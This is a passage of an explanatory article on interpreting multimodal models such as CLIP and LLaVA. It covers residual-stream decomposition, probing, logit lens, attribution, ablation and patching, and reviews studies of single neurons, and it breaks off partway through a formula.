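# Interpreting multimodal models at the level of neurons, components, layers and architecture

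## The models, the units and the kinds of evidence

Multimodal models are neural networks that handle more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Interpretability research on these models tries to explain how they turn an input into an output by identifying which parts of the network contribute and what information those parts carry. A researcher may study a single number inside the network, a trained block of billions of weights, or the external behavior of the complete system. A result about one of these does not automatically hold for another.

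Most of the methods need access to a model's internal values, which companies rarely give for their commercial systems. Published work therefore relies heavily on open models, many of them with about 7 billion weights. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts the output of any layer from 16 open vision-language models and more than 30 variants of them. A vision-language model (VLM) is any model that takes images and text as input. Most of the experiments use VLMs of two designs.

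### CLIP and LLaVA

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a single vector (a list of numbers), and the two vectors have the same length, so a dot product can compare them directly. With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, the similarity of image $I$ and text $T$ is

$$\text{sim}(I,T)=\frac{f(I)\cdot g(T)}{\|f(I)\|\,\|g(T)\|}.$$

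OpenAI trained both encoders on batches of captioned images, adjusting the weights so that this number rose when an image was paired with its own caption and fell when it was paired with another caption from the batch. This is why such models are called *contrastive*. The training produces one shared space in which a photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" lie close together. CLIP cannot generate text, so to classify a picture, a user supplies several candidate captions and picks the one whose vector lies nearest to the picture's. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) names this sort of classification and image retrieval as the tasks that suit contrastive models best.

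LLaVA belongs to the other design, the multimodal large language model (MLLM), which does generate text. Its developers joined an existing vision encoder to an existing language model with a smaller network, the connector. In LLaVA the connector is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is layers of weights with a simple non-linear function in between. Other MLLMs use a more elaborate connector. Lin and colleagues mention the Q-former, a small transformer that compresses the image into a fixed number of vectors.

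Suppose a user gives LLaVA-1.5-7B a photograph of a cat on a mat and asks "What animal is on the mat?" The software first scales the picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, which is CLIP's image encoder, then divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and outputs one vector for each, 576 in all. LLaVA uses these patch vectors and does not use the summary vector that CLIP would compare with captions, so each vector still corresponds to a particular place in the picture. The connector converts each patch vector into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the size of the language model's input vectors. These converted vectors are called visual tokens.

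A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for each one. The visual and text tokens form one sequence, normally with the visual tokens first, and the language model passes it through 32 layers that apply the same weights to both kinds of token. An output layer, the unembedding matrix, then turns the final vector at the last position into a score (a *logit*) for every token in the vocabulary. If "cat" scores highest, the software appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next token.

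In this process, each position can draw information only from itself and earlier positions. Since the picture comes before the question, the question cannot affect what the model computes at the visual positions, and the model can combine the two only from the question's positions onward. CLIP combines the two inputs even later, when it computes the similarity score.

### The residual stream as a sum

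Inside the language model, every position in the sequence has its own vector, and each layer changes that vector by adding to it. This running total is the *residual stream*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for language models, split a layer's addition into the outputs of its attention heads and the output of its MLP block. In slightly simplified notation, with $x_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$,

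$$x_i^{l+1}=x_i^{l}+\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_i^{l,h}+m_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_i^l$ that of the MLP block, which acts on the vector after the heads have made their additions. Applying the equation once per layer gives the final vector:

$$x_i^{L}=x_i^{0}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_i^{l,h}+m_i^{l}\Big).$$

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$ (the weights add up to one), and its output is a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions:

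$$a_i^{l,h}=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^{l,h}\;x_j^{l}\,W_V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}.$$

Heads are the only parts of the language model that carry anything across positions. Whatever "cat" in the answer owes to the photograph must at some point have passed through them. The MLP block, on the other hand, works on each position separately, and its output is itself a sum,

$$m_i^{l}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_{i,n}^{l}\,v_n^{l},\qquad s_{i,n}^{l}=\sigma\big(\tilde{x}_i^{l}\cdot k_n^{l}\big),$$

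with $\tilde{x}_i^l$ for the vector that enters the block and $\sigma$ for the non-linear function.

The units follow from these equations. A *neuron* is one term of the last sum, consisting of the scalar activation $s$, its input weights $k$ and its output weights $v$. A *component* is one head or one MLP block. A *layer* is everything inside the large brackets for one value of $l$. Researchers also use the word for the resulting vector $x^{l+1}$, which contains whatever earlier layers put there as well as what this layer adds. A *module* is a large trained part of the system. The three modules are the language model, which the full sum describes, the vision encoder, which has its own layers and residual stream, and the connector. The *architecture* is the overall design, meaning which modules a model has and where it combines the modalities.

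Zhang and colleagues simplify the model by leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale a vector before each block processes it. Without them the sum is still exact, but the step from the final vector to the logits becomes approximate, because it includes one more rescaling that depends on all the terms together. The description above also simplifies the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses a gated MLP. Each neuron in it has two sets of input weights and multiplies the two results, one of them after the non-linear function. The output side works as described above.

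### How many units there are

The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B is Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. It has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads. Each layer's MLP block has 11,008 neurons, for a total of 352,256. The final vector at any position is therefore the sum of 1,057 terms: the starting vector, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs. These figures exclude the vision encoder's heads and neurons.

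| Unit | Number | Pairs | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 496 | about 4.3 billion |
| Attention head | 1,024 | 523,776 | about 10^308 |
| MLP neuron | 352,256 | about 62 billion | about 10^106,040 |

The simplest way to find out which neurons matter for an answer is to switch them off one at a time and rerun the model after each change. For one image and one question, this takes 352,256 runs. At an illustrative speed of ten runs a second, it would finish in just under ten hours, which is feasible. Testing every pair at the same speed would take nearly 200 years. Listing every subset is possible only in theory, because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ combinations, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal interpretability.

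This matters because neurons don't act independently. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to push the answer towards "cat". Removing just one changes nothing, so a search that tests every neuron individually would miss both. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies in which something similar happened with attention heads, where other heads compensated for the one the experimenters had removed. A complete search over single units therefore finds only the effects that units have on their own. To look for groups, researchers use shortcuts, such as adding units greedily, taking the top few from a ranking, or estimating effects from gradients, but none of these is guaranteed to find the right group.

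Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than in the count above, to mean any single coordinate of any activation vector, including the residual stream and a head's output. It is therefore risky to compare neuron counts, or the "percentage of important neurons", between papers without checking how the term is defined in each.

### Token position

To measure a unit in the table above, a study must also choose which positions to use, because the model computes every neuron again at each position. A prompt with 576 visual tokens and 24 text tokens therefore produces about 211 million neuron activations. The study may use the final position, where the answer appears, or the patches that show the cat, or an average over the sequence.

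The choice of token position can determine the result. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment on factual recall by Meng and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-2 XL and prompts such as "The Space Needle is in". MLP blocks in the earlier layers mattered at the tokens that name the subject, and attention mattered in later layers at the last token. Looking only at the last token would have missed the role of the MLP blocks. Averaging over positions is not a safe alternative. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, cites an earlier finding that such averaging destroys information.

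Token position is better treated as a second axis, separate from the choice of unit, although surveys and papers often refer to a "token level" as if it sat between neurons and layers. A study of "the visual tokens at layer 20" examines a layer's output at 576 positions, and another study may examine one neuron at the same positions. A position's place in the sequence also limits where its information can come from. In LLaVA, information at a visual position can come only from the picture and any text before it, whereas information at the final position may also come from the question or from the language model's general expectations about the subject.

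### Reading out, crediting and changing

The third choice, after unit and position, is what to do with the activations. Methods fall into groups that support quite different conclusions.

*Probing* tests what information can be read from an activation. The researcher runs the model on many labelled images, records a vector $z$ for each, and trains a small classifier, typically $\hat{y}=\text{softmax}(W_P z)$, to predict the label from $z$ while the model's weights stay fixed. If the classifier does well on new images, the vector contains the information in an accessible form, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might recover the colour of the mat from a vector that plays no part in naming the animal. A flexible probe can also learn the task by itself, so researchers prefer linear probes and sometimes train the same probe on arbitrary labels as a control.

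The *logit lens* requires no training. It takes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model normally applies after its last layer, and applies it to a vector $z$ from earlier in the model to get $p=\text{softmax}(zW_U)$. The most probable words are then used to interpret $z$. This works to the extent that middle layers encode things in the same directions as the last layer. Zhang and colleagues warn that this assumption is weaker for vectors inside the attention and MLP blocks than for the residual stream. Meaningless output is therefore poor evidence that a vector encodes nothing, since it may encode information in a form the logit lens can't decode.

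*Attribution* assigns each unit a share of the credit for the output. The sum in the residual stream suggests the most direct way to do this. Ignoring the final rescaling, the logit of a word $w$ is the dot product of the final vector with the column $u_w$ of the unembedding matrix, and so it splits into one contribution per component:

$$\text{logit}_w = x_i^0\cdot u_w+\sum_{l,h}a_i^{l,h}\cdot u_w+\sum_l m_i^l\cdot u_w.$$

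A head with a large positive term for "cat" pushes the answer towards "cat". This method measures only a head's direct effect on the output, so it can miss heads that act through later ones. For example, a head in layer 5 may move information about the cat to a position where a head in layer 20 uses it. The layer 5 head's measured contribution may then be near zero even if the head is indispensable.

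Gradients take an activation's indirect effects into account. The gradient of an output $F$ with respect to an activation $o$ measures how fast the output changes when the activation changes slightly, and the product $\nabla_o F\cdot o$ estimates the effect of removing the activation. This estimate assumes a linear relation, so it is inaccurate where the relation is nonlinear. For example, if the probability of "cat" is already 0.999, small changes hardly affect it, and the gradient is tiny even for units on which the answer depends. *Integrated gradients* reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from a baseline value $\tilde{o}$ to the actual one. The credits assigned to the activation's coordinates then add up exactly to $F(o)-F(\tilde{o})$. Ranking units by the size of their activations takes the least computation, but Zhang and colleagues recommend it only as a first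 screening, because a later layer may cancel a large value.

Then there are methods that change something. *Ablation* removes a unit's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and records the effect on the output. *Activation patching* replaces the unit's value with the value it had in another run. Mueller and colleagues put both under one formula, the *indirect effect*. For an input $x$, an output measure $m$ and a unit $z$ whose normal value is $z_1$,

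$$\text{IE}=m(x\mid z=z_1)-m\big(x\mid \text{do}(z=z_2)\big),$$

where "do" means that the experimenter forces $z$ to the value $z_2$ and lets the rest of the computation run on from there.

To illustrate patching, suppose we have the photograph of the cat and a second one with a dog in the same place. Let $m$ be the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog", and suppose it is 4 for the cat picture and −3 for the dog picture. We run the dog picture again, but at the image patches showing the animal, we replace one layer's output with that layer's output from the cat run. If $m$ rises to 2.25, patching has recovered 5.25 of the 7 points between the two runs, or 75%. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review of such methods, calls this direction *denoising* and treats it as a test of whether the patched activations suffice to restore the answer. The opposite direction,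 *noising*, puts activations from the dog run into the cat run and tests whether the originals were necessary. The two tests can disagree when two units each carry the information, because patching either one may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

Interventions are the best available evidence that a unit affects an answer, but they have limits. Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it never takes in ordinary use, in which case part of the damage comes from giving later layers an unusual input; replacing the value with its average is milder. Adding random noise to the picture raises a similar worry. Golovanevsky and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, instead use pairs of images that differ in one concept, as with the cat and the dog. Any effect is shown only for the chosen pair and measure, and an effect near zero may just mean that other units compensated.

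| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a classifier on activations | The information is present and accessible |
| Logit lens | Applies the output layer to an earlier vector | The vector points towards certain words |
| Attribution | Splits or differentiates the output | The unit probably contributes |
| Ablation | Removes the unit's contribution | The output depends on the unit |
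| Patching | Inserts a value from another run | The unit carries the difference between the two runs |

Zhang and colleagues call ablation and patching "causal attribution", while many other researchers use "attribution" only for gradients and similar scores. Mueller and colleagues argue that a gradient is not causal evidence, however well it may approximate a patching result, because it predicts the effect of a change without anyone making that change. In practice, researchers use gradients and similar scores to shortlist units and then check the shortlist with interventions, since patching takes at least one run of the model per unit.

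Causal testing has lagged behind in multimodal research. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that causal tracing, a form of activation patching, was still used relatively little in multimodal models, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still describes most interpretability work on VLMs as high-level or correlational. The method behind a claim such as "layer X processes objects" is therefore worth checking.

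### How surveys divide the field

Unit, position and method vary independently, so there is no single obvious way to sort the literature, and the main surveys sort it differently.

*Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first divides its subject into data, model, and training and inference. It then divides "model" into tokens, embeddings (the vectors that represent an image or a text), neurons, layers and architecture. Tokens and embeddings are not sizes of unit in the way that neurons and layers are, so the list is not a scale from small to large. The survey puts attention heads and MLP blocks under "layer", so studies of single heads appear among studies of how whole layers transform representations. "Architecture" covers both explanations of a complete model's behaviour and the design of models that are easier to explain.

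The survey's categories overlap, and some studies appear twice because they work at two levels. A study by Gandelsman and colleagues that splits CLIP's image vector into contributions from patches, layers and heads appears among both the token-level and the layer-level papers. MMNeuron, a study of neurons that specialise in particular visual domains, appears under both neurons and layers.

Lin and colleagues classify work by model family (contrastive VLMs, generative VLMs and text-to-image diffusion models), by whether the technique came from research on language models or was new, and by application, but not by level. The argument for putting family first is that the same method can give different results in different families. In language models, causal tracing pointed to middle-layer MLP blocks as the site of factual recall. Lin and colleagues report that in diffusion models it found visual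 concepts such as artistic style spread across the layers of the image-generating network, though researchers could localise them in the text encoder. The drawback of the scheme is that results about a neuron and results about an entire layer can be grouped together under one technique.

Mueller and colleagues sort interpretability work by the unit on which the experimenter intervenes, which they call the *mediator* because it stands causally between input and output. Their survey is mostly about language models, but the scheme transfers easily to multimodal ones. The units range from full layers and blocks through neurons and heads to directions in activation space that do not line up with any single neuron. They describe the main trade-off as granularity against number. There are so few layers that even slow methods can cover all of them, but a layer does so many things at once that learning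 "layer 12 matters" explains little. Neurons are more specific and still finite in number, although many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Arbitrary directions can match a concept much more closely, but there are infinitely many of them, and finding the useful ones usually means training an additional tool whose errors affect the result. Heads are hard to place on this scale. They are few, and they capture relations between tokens that no single neuron activation can express, but a head's output is a vector and may serve several functions.

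The most recent of these schemes comes from a survey by Zhang and colleagues, published in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. It also starts from the object under study (token embeddings, the residual stream, attention, MLP blocks and learned features), then pairs each object with methods for locating a behaviour and methods for steering it. The survey covers only language models, so its scheme fits the language-model part of LLaVA well but has no category for a connector or a vision encoder.

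An experiment might ablate single heads in LLaVA's language model while it answers questions about pictures. Dang and colleagues would classify this as layer-level work, Lin and colleagues as causal analysis of a generative VLM, and both Mueller and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues as a study of heads. None of these categories specifies the positions at which the experimenter removed the heads' output, which can matter as much as the choice of heads in a sequence of 576 visual tokens followed by a short question.

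## Single neurons

Most research on single neurons starts with a neuron that seems to represent something people can name, such as a horse or an angry voice. How much to trust that label depends on how researchers chose it and what happened to the model's output when they altered the neuron.

### Two meanings of "multimodal neuron"

The term "multimodal neuron" goes back to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), which found individual neurons in CLIP's image encoder that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing. For example, neuron 244 in the penultimate layer of the CLIP model RN50x4 responds to photos of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to pictures of the word "spider". The paper compares this neuron with one in the human brain that responds to photos and sketches of the actress Halle Berry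 and to her written name. It also contrasts the CLIP neuron with one from an older image classifier, Inception v1, which responds to faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces.

CLIP's image encoder receives the words in these tests only as pixels in the picture, so neuron 244 links the look of a spider to the look of a printed word, and its behavior isn't evidence about the text encoder. Because of this kind of link, sticking a label with the wrong word on an object can make CLIP misclassify it. RN50x4 is a convolutional network, so "neuron" here means a channel, one filter that the network applies everywhere in the picture, rather than a hidden unit of an MLP block.

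Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, used the term differently, for neurons in a language model's MLP blocks that respond to something in an image and make the matching text more likely as the model's next word. They studied LiMBeR-BEIT, which joins the language model GPT-J 6B to the image encoder BEIT. GPT-J was trained only on text and BEIT only on images. Only a linear layer between them was trained on captioned images, while GPT-J's weights stayed frozen. So if a neuron in GPT-J responds to a picture of a horse and makes the word "horse" more likely, its connection to the word must have been learned from text alone.

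Schwettmann and colleagues first checked whether the linear layer already translates image patches into words. They took 1,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with human captions and outlined objects, and looked up the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each converted patch vector. They then used CLIP to score how well those tokens matched the photograph. The average was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from the human captions. By this measure, the linear layer's output does no better than random vectors, but it must carry information about the image in some other form, because the model goes on to write competent captions.

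### Finding and labelling a neuron

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, or about 459,000 in total, which is too many to inspect by hand. Schwettmann and colleagues began with attribution. For the first noun $c$ in a generated caption, with logit $y_c$, they gave neuron $k$ at image patch $p$ the score

$$g_{k,c}=Z_p^k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_p^k},$$

where $Z_p^k$ is the neuron's value before the non-linear function. One backward pass through the model yields the score for every neuron. They kept the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image. Most of these lay between layers 5 and 10.

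They then labelled each neuron by applying the logit lens to its output weights and listing the words that these promote. This needs no image, because the weights are fixed. Neuron 2019 in layer 14 gives "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Many neurons give fragments of words instead. Schwettmann and colleagues called a neuron interpretable if at least seven of its top ten tokens were English words of three letters or more, and half of the high-scoring neurons did not meet this criterion. The labels that passed matched their images almost as well as the model's own captions did (23.43 against 23.62 on the CLIP score, with 21.74 for a random baseline). But a list of labelled neurons leaves out the other half, which had scored just as highly for their influence on the caption.

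The oldest way to label a neuron is to run many images through the model and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. This is quick and often persuasive, but covers only the extreme end of the neuron's activity. A neuron whose ten strongest images all show horses may also respond, a little less strongly, to thousands of images without one. Schwettmann and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a measurement. They laid out each neuron's activations as a 14 by 14 map of the image, kept roughly the top 5%, and measured how much this area overlapped with outlines people had drawn around objects. In all 12 categories they tested, the multimodal neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers.

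None of this shows that the model uses the neurons, so they also ran an ablation. Removing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while removing 6,400 random neurons from the same layers changed little. This is good causal evidence that the model uses the group, which makes up about 1.4% of GPT-J's neurons. It is much weaker evidence about any single neuron, such as neuron 2019, which is labelled "horse", because the 80% drop came from removing thousands of neurons together.

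### Counting how often a neuron fires

A further way to label neurons is to compare how often they fire on different sorts of input. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, did this for five domains: everyday scenes, medical images, driving, documents, and remote sensing (pictures of the ground from above). They ran LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, two MLLMs built on Vicuna-7B, on questions from each domain and counted a neuron as active at a token if its activation was above zero. If $p_{u,i}$ is the fraction of tokens in domain $i$ at which neuron $u$ is active, the score is the entropy of these fractions after rescaling them to add up to one:

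$$p'_{u,i}=\frac{p_{u,i}}{\sum_j p_{u,j}},\qquad \text{DAPE}_u=-\sum_i p'_{u,i}\log p'_{u,i}.$$

The entropy is high when a neuron fires equally often everywhere and low when its activity is concentrated in one or two domains. Three invented neurons illustrate the calculation, with natural logarithms:

| Neuron | Everyday | Medical | Driving | Documents | Remote sensing | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
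| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1.61 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 32% | 0.78 |
| C | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.32% | 0.78 |

For neuron B, four of the rescaled values are 0.05 and the fifth is 0.80, so the entropy is $4\times0.05\times3.00+0.80\times0.22$, or about 0.78. Neuron C fires a hundred times less often but gets the same score, because the rescaling discards the overall rate. Huo and colleagues classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in each module as domain-specific, and assigned a neuron to a domain only if its original firing rate there exceeded a threshold. That threshold would probably exclude neuron C.

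Many of the "domain-specific" neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model must belong to more than one domain, because one per cent of the model's neurons is about 3,500, but the counts that Huo and colleagues report for the five domains add up to 5,677. Remote sensing had the most, with 2,120, and documents the fewest, with 423. Huo and colleagues also proposed a three-stage account of how the language model processes images, based on how these neurons are distributed across its layers.

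Deactivating the neurons had a small effect. The largest drop was in LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on remote sensing, from 42.5% to 38.5%, after Huo and colleagues deactivated that domain's neurons in every module. The "10%" in their abstract matches this drop if it is a relative figure. On documents the score fell by 2.2 points, but on driving questions it rose from 20.6 to 24.2. InstructBLIP's accuracy on medical images also rose, from 28.1% to 32.6%, when they deactivated only that domain's neurons in the language model. The rises are as large as the falls, and they did not measure accuracy after deactivating random neurons for comparison, so even the 4-point drop may be partly noise.

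Huo and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully use domain-specific information. They may be right, but the numbers would be the same if the selected neurons did not store that information, or if other neurons stored it too.

### When an active neuron changes nothing

These neurons suggest that ranking by activity can select neurons that have little effect on the model. Huo and colleagues selected them because they fire more in one domain than in others, but deactivating the ones in LLaVA-NeXT's language model moved the final layer's hidden states by at most 0.1% of their length. Deactivating the ones in the vision encoder moved the hidden states by 17% to 50%, but deactivating the same number of random neurons moved them by 8% to 33%. Accuracy hardly changed when either the language model's or the vision encoder's selected neurons were deactivated.

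A neuron can be strongly active without affecting the model's choice between two tokens. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10, and its output vector has a dot product of 0.30 with the unembedding columns for both "cat" and "dog". It adds 3 to both logits. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the choice between cat and dog doesn't change. If the dot products were 0.30 and 0.28, the neuron would add only 0.2 to the difference. A strongly active neuron may also make no difference because later layers cancel its output or other neurons do the same job.

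Activity alone is therefore only a first screening. Work on CLIP shows that it is equally unsafe to assume a neuron does nothing when ablating it has no detectable effect.

### Second-order effects in CLIP

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) found that the two obvious measurements for describing neurons in CLIP's image encoder fail. A neuron's direct effect on the output is nearly the same for every image, so it can't explain why CLIP distinguishes images. Ablating the neuron reveals little, because many neurons encode the same concept and the rest of the network compensates for the loss, which is called self-repair.

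They measured a route in between, from the neuron through the later attention heads to the output. The versions of CLIP they used are transformers with an extra position, the class token, whose final vector becomes the image vector after multiplication by a projection matrix $P$. A neuron $n$ in layer $l$ with activation $s_{i,n}^l$ at patch $i$ adds $s_{i,n}^l v_n^l$ to the residual stream there. A later head then carries part of this to the class token, in proportion to its attention weight $A_{0i}$ for that patch. Summing over all later heads and all positions gives the *second-order effect* on image $I$, here in the notation of the earlier equations:

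$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \big(s_{i,n}^{l}\,A_{0i}^{l',h}\big)\,\big(v_n^{l}\,W_V^{l',h}W_O^{l',h}P\big).$$

The first bracket is a number that depends on the image, and the second is a vector that depends only on the model's weights. If a neuron's activation at a patch is 3 and a head's attention weight on that patch is 0.2, the neuron contributes 0.6 times that head's vector. If the attention weight is zero, the neuron contributes nothing through that head, however active it is.

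To find out which second-order effects matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 images, then measured CLIP's accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. In ViT-B-32, a CLIP model with 12 layers, accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10. For layer 9, it fell to 29.6%, compared with 52.3% in an ordinary ablation, which averaged the activations themselves and let the later layers respond. The layer looks much less important when self-repair is possible.

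Two regularities made the neurons easier to describe. Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. Averaging away its small effects on all the other images barely changed accuracy, whereas averaging away the 100 largest did real damage. A neuron's effects also lie roughly along one direction. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each effect with

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l,$$

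where the direction $r_n^l$ and the offset $b_n^l$ are fixed and only the number $x_n^l(I)$ varies with the image, and accuracy hardly dropped. In layer 9 this direction accounts for only 48% of the variance, so "one direction" is a good summary of what matters for classification and a rough one of everything the neuron does. For ordinary ablation effects, the corresponding figure was 11%.

### One neuron, several concepts

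The direction $r_n^l$ lies in CLIP's shared space of images and text, so a weighted sum of text vectors can approximate it. Gandelsman and colleagues used a standard algorithm to choose the texts from a large pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words. The results show that a single label would often mislead. The top words for neuron 2914 in layer 9 include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". When the pool consisted of image descriptions, the list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff.

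This neuron is polysemantic and easy to mislabel. The images with its largest effects show both cars and boats, but the mixture is clearer in the top 50 than in the top 10, so someone who looked at only a handful could reasonably call it a car neuron. Ablating it would seem to confirm the label, since that should affect cars. It should also affect yachts, but the experimenter would only discover this by testing them. A list of four words is also an incomplete description, because it took 128 texts per neuron to bring CLIP close to its original accuracy.

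It isn't always obvious whether a neuron detects one concept or several. Neuron 244 in RN50x4 responds to both spiders and Spider-Man, which could be considered a single spider theme. Cars and bullmastiffs are harder to fit under one description.

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions by using them to fool CLIP. To get dogs classified as deer, they picked the neurons that most affect that distinction and collected words linked to deer through these neurons. They then had a language model and an image generator produce pictures of dogs that included the associated objects. On average, 22.7 of 100 pictures fooled a classifier that had to choose between the two animals, compared with 0.3 when they started from random neurons. For the other four pairs of classes, the figure was between 5 and 8. The descriptions therefore capture some of the model's confusions, but not enough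 to predict its mistakes reliably.

Polysemantic neurons also make models harder to edit precisely. A developer who switched off neuron 2914 to change how CLIP handles limousines would also affect how it handles boats. This is the main argument for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate such mixtures into features with one meaning each.

### Neurons shared by sound, text and faces

Recent work has returned to the idea that a single neuron can respond to a concept in several forms, this time in MLLMs that accept audio. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model recognises an angry voice with the same neurons that respond to the written statement that someone is angry. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 on four tasks: recognising animal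 sounds, emotions, the speaker's gender and the language spoken.

For each label, such as "angry", they ran the model on recordings and, separately, on short sentences like "The speaker feels angry." They averaged each neuron's activation and subtracted its average for the task's other labels, which removes neurons that are highly active on every input. They then listed the top 100 or 200 neurons for sound and the same number for text, and took the neurons on both lists as *cross-modal concept neurons*. If two lists of 200 shared 40 neurons, their Jaccard overlap (the number shared divided by the number on either list) would be 40/360, or 0.11. This is far more than chance, since two random lists of 200 from the roughly 530,000 MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni would usually share none.

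Lists for the same label overlapped significantly more than lists for different labels in all nine combinations of model and task where Lin, Yang and colleagues could test this. They could not test gender because two labels are too few. Comparing entire activation vectors would have missed most of this effect, because neurons unrelated to any label dominate the vectors. Whether the labels matched explained less than 10% of the variation in cosine similarity between sound and text (less than 2% outside the animal task), compared with 9% to 92% of the variation in overlap between lists.

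They then intervened in two ways. In the steering test, they used text alone to compute how activations differ between two labels, such as "happy" and "sad", and added that difference to the cross-modal neurons while the model processed a recording. Steering these neurons produced the target answer significantly more often than steering random neurons for 42 of 72 combinations of model and label. In the most striking case, steering made Qwen2.5-Omni answer "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of the time without steering and 45% with the best random set.

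The other test set the neurons for a whole task to zero, in increasing numbers. In 10 of 12 cases, accuracy on that task began to fall before accuracy on the other tasks did. For emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy began to fall at 1,618 neurons, while accuracy on the other tasks didn't fall until 71,812. Both exceptions were in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where steering also worked for only 7 of 24 labels. Its language model stayed frozen during audio training and also receives a written transcript of any speech, but with only three models it isn't possible to tell which difference is responsible.

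In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) directly compared two kinds of perception, using five emotions and three models that accept both images and sound: Gemma-4-12B-it, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. For each emotion, they recorded how often every neuron fired on 100 correctly recognised examples. They then scored each neuron by the gap between its highest and second-highest firing rates. Unlike the entropy score, this score is always low for neurons that rarely fire. In the table above, neuron B would score 30 percentage points and neuron C only 0.3. They selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion, about 2,650 in Qwen2.5-Omni.

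The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the emotion whose neurons they switched off, averaged over the five emotions.

| Model | Faces, neurons from faces | Faces, neurons from speech | Speech, neurons from speech | Speech, neurons from faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B-it | −25.8 | −18.1 | −14.9 | −8.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −10.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −10.4 | −7.2 | −11.7 | −7.3 |

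Accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than 3 points, and random masks of the same size changed overall accuracy by at most about 1 point. Multiplying the activations by 1.5 had the opposite effect. So the neurons identified from speech also matter for faces, and vice versa, though usually less than neurons identified from the same source. The speech results deserve less weight because the models were poor at the task. MiniCPM-o-4.5 scored 27.5% with five options, where guessing would give 20%.

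A serious alternative explanation is that these neurons represent the model's answer. In both studies, they tend to lie in the middle and later layers, where a model may already be settling on an answer. Neurons for the answer "anger" would serve voices and faces alike even if the model perceived the two completely separately. Zhao and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and had the models reply with a letter, which makes a link to the answer's wording less likely but doesn't exclude neurons for the chosen category. Lin, Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni. On the emotion task, deactivation still worked when they restricted it to the audio tokens, where the model can't yet be choosing an option because the question and its options come later.

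### Five neurons that LLaVA cannot do without

All these interventions involve hundreds or thousands of neurons and affect particular answers. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for the smallest number whose removal would stop a model from producing meaningful text at all. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B 300 images from each of ten object categories, asked for a description, and ranked the neurons by

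$$\mathcal{I}_{u}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_i}{\partial a_{u,i}}\right|^{\alpha}|a_{u,i}|,$$

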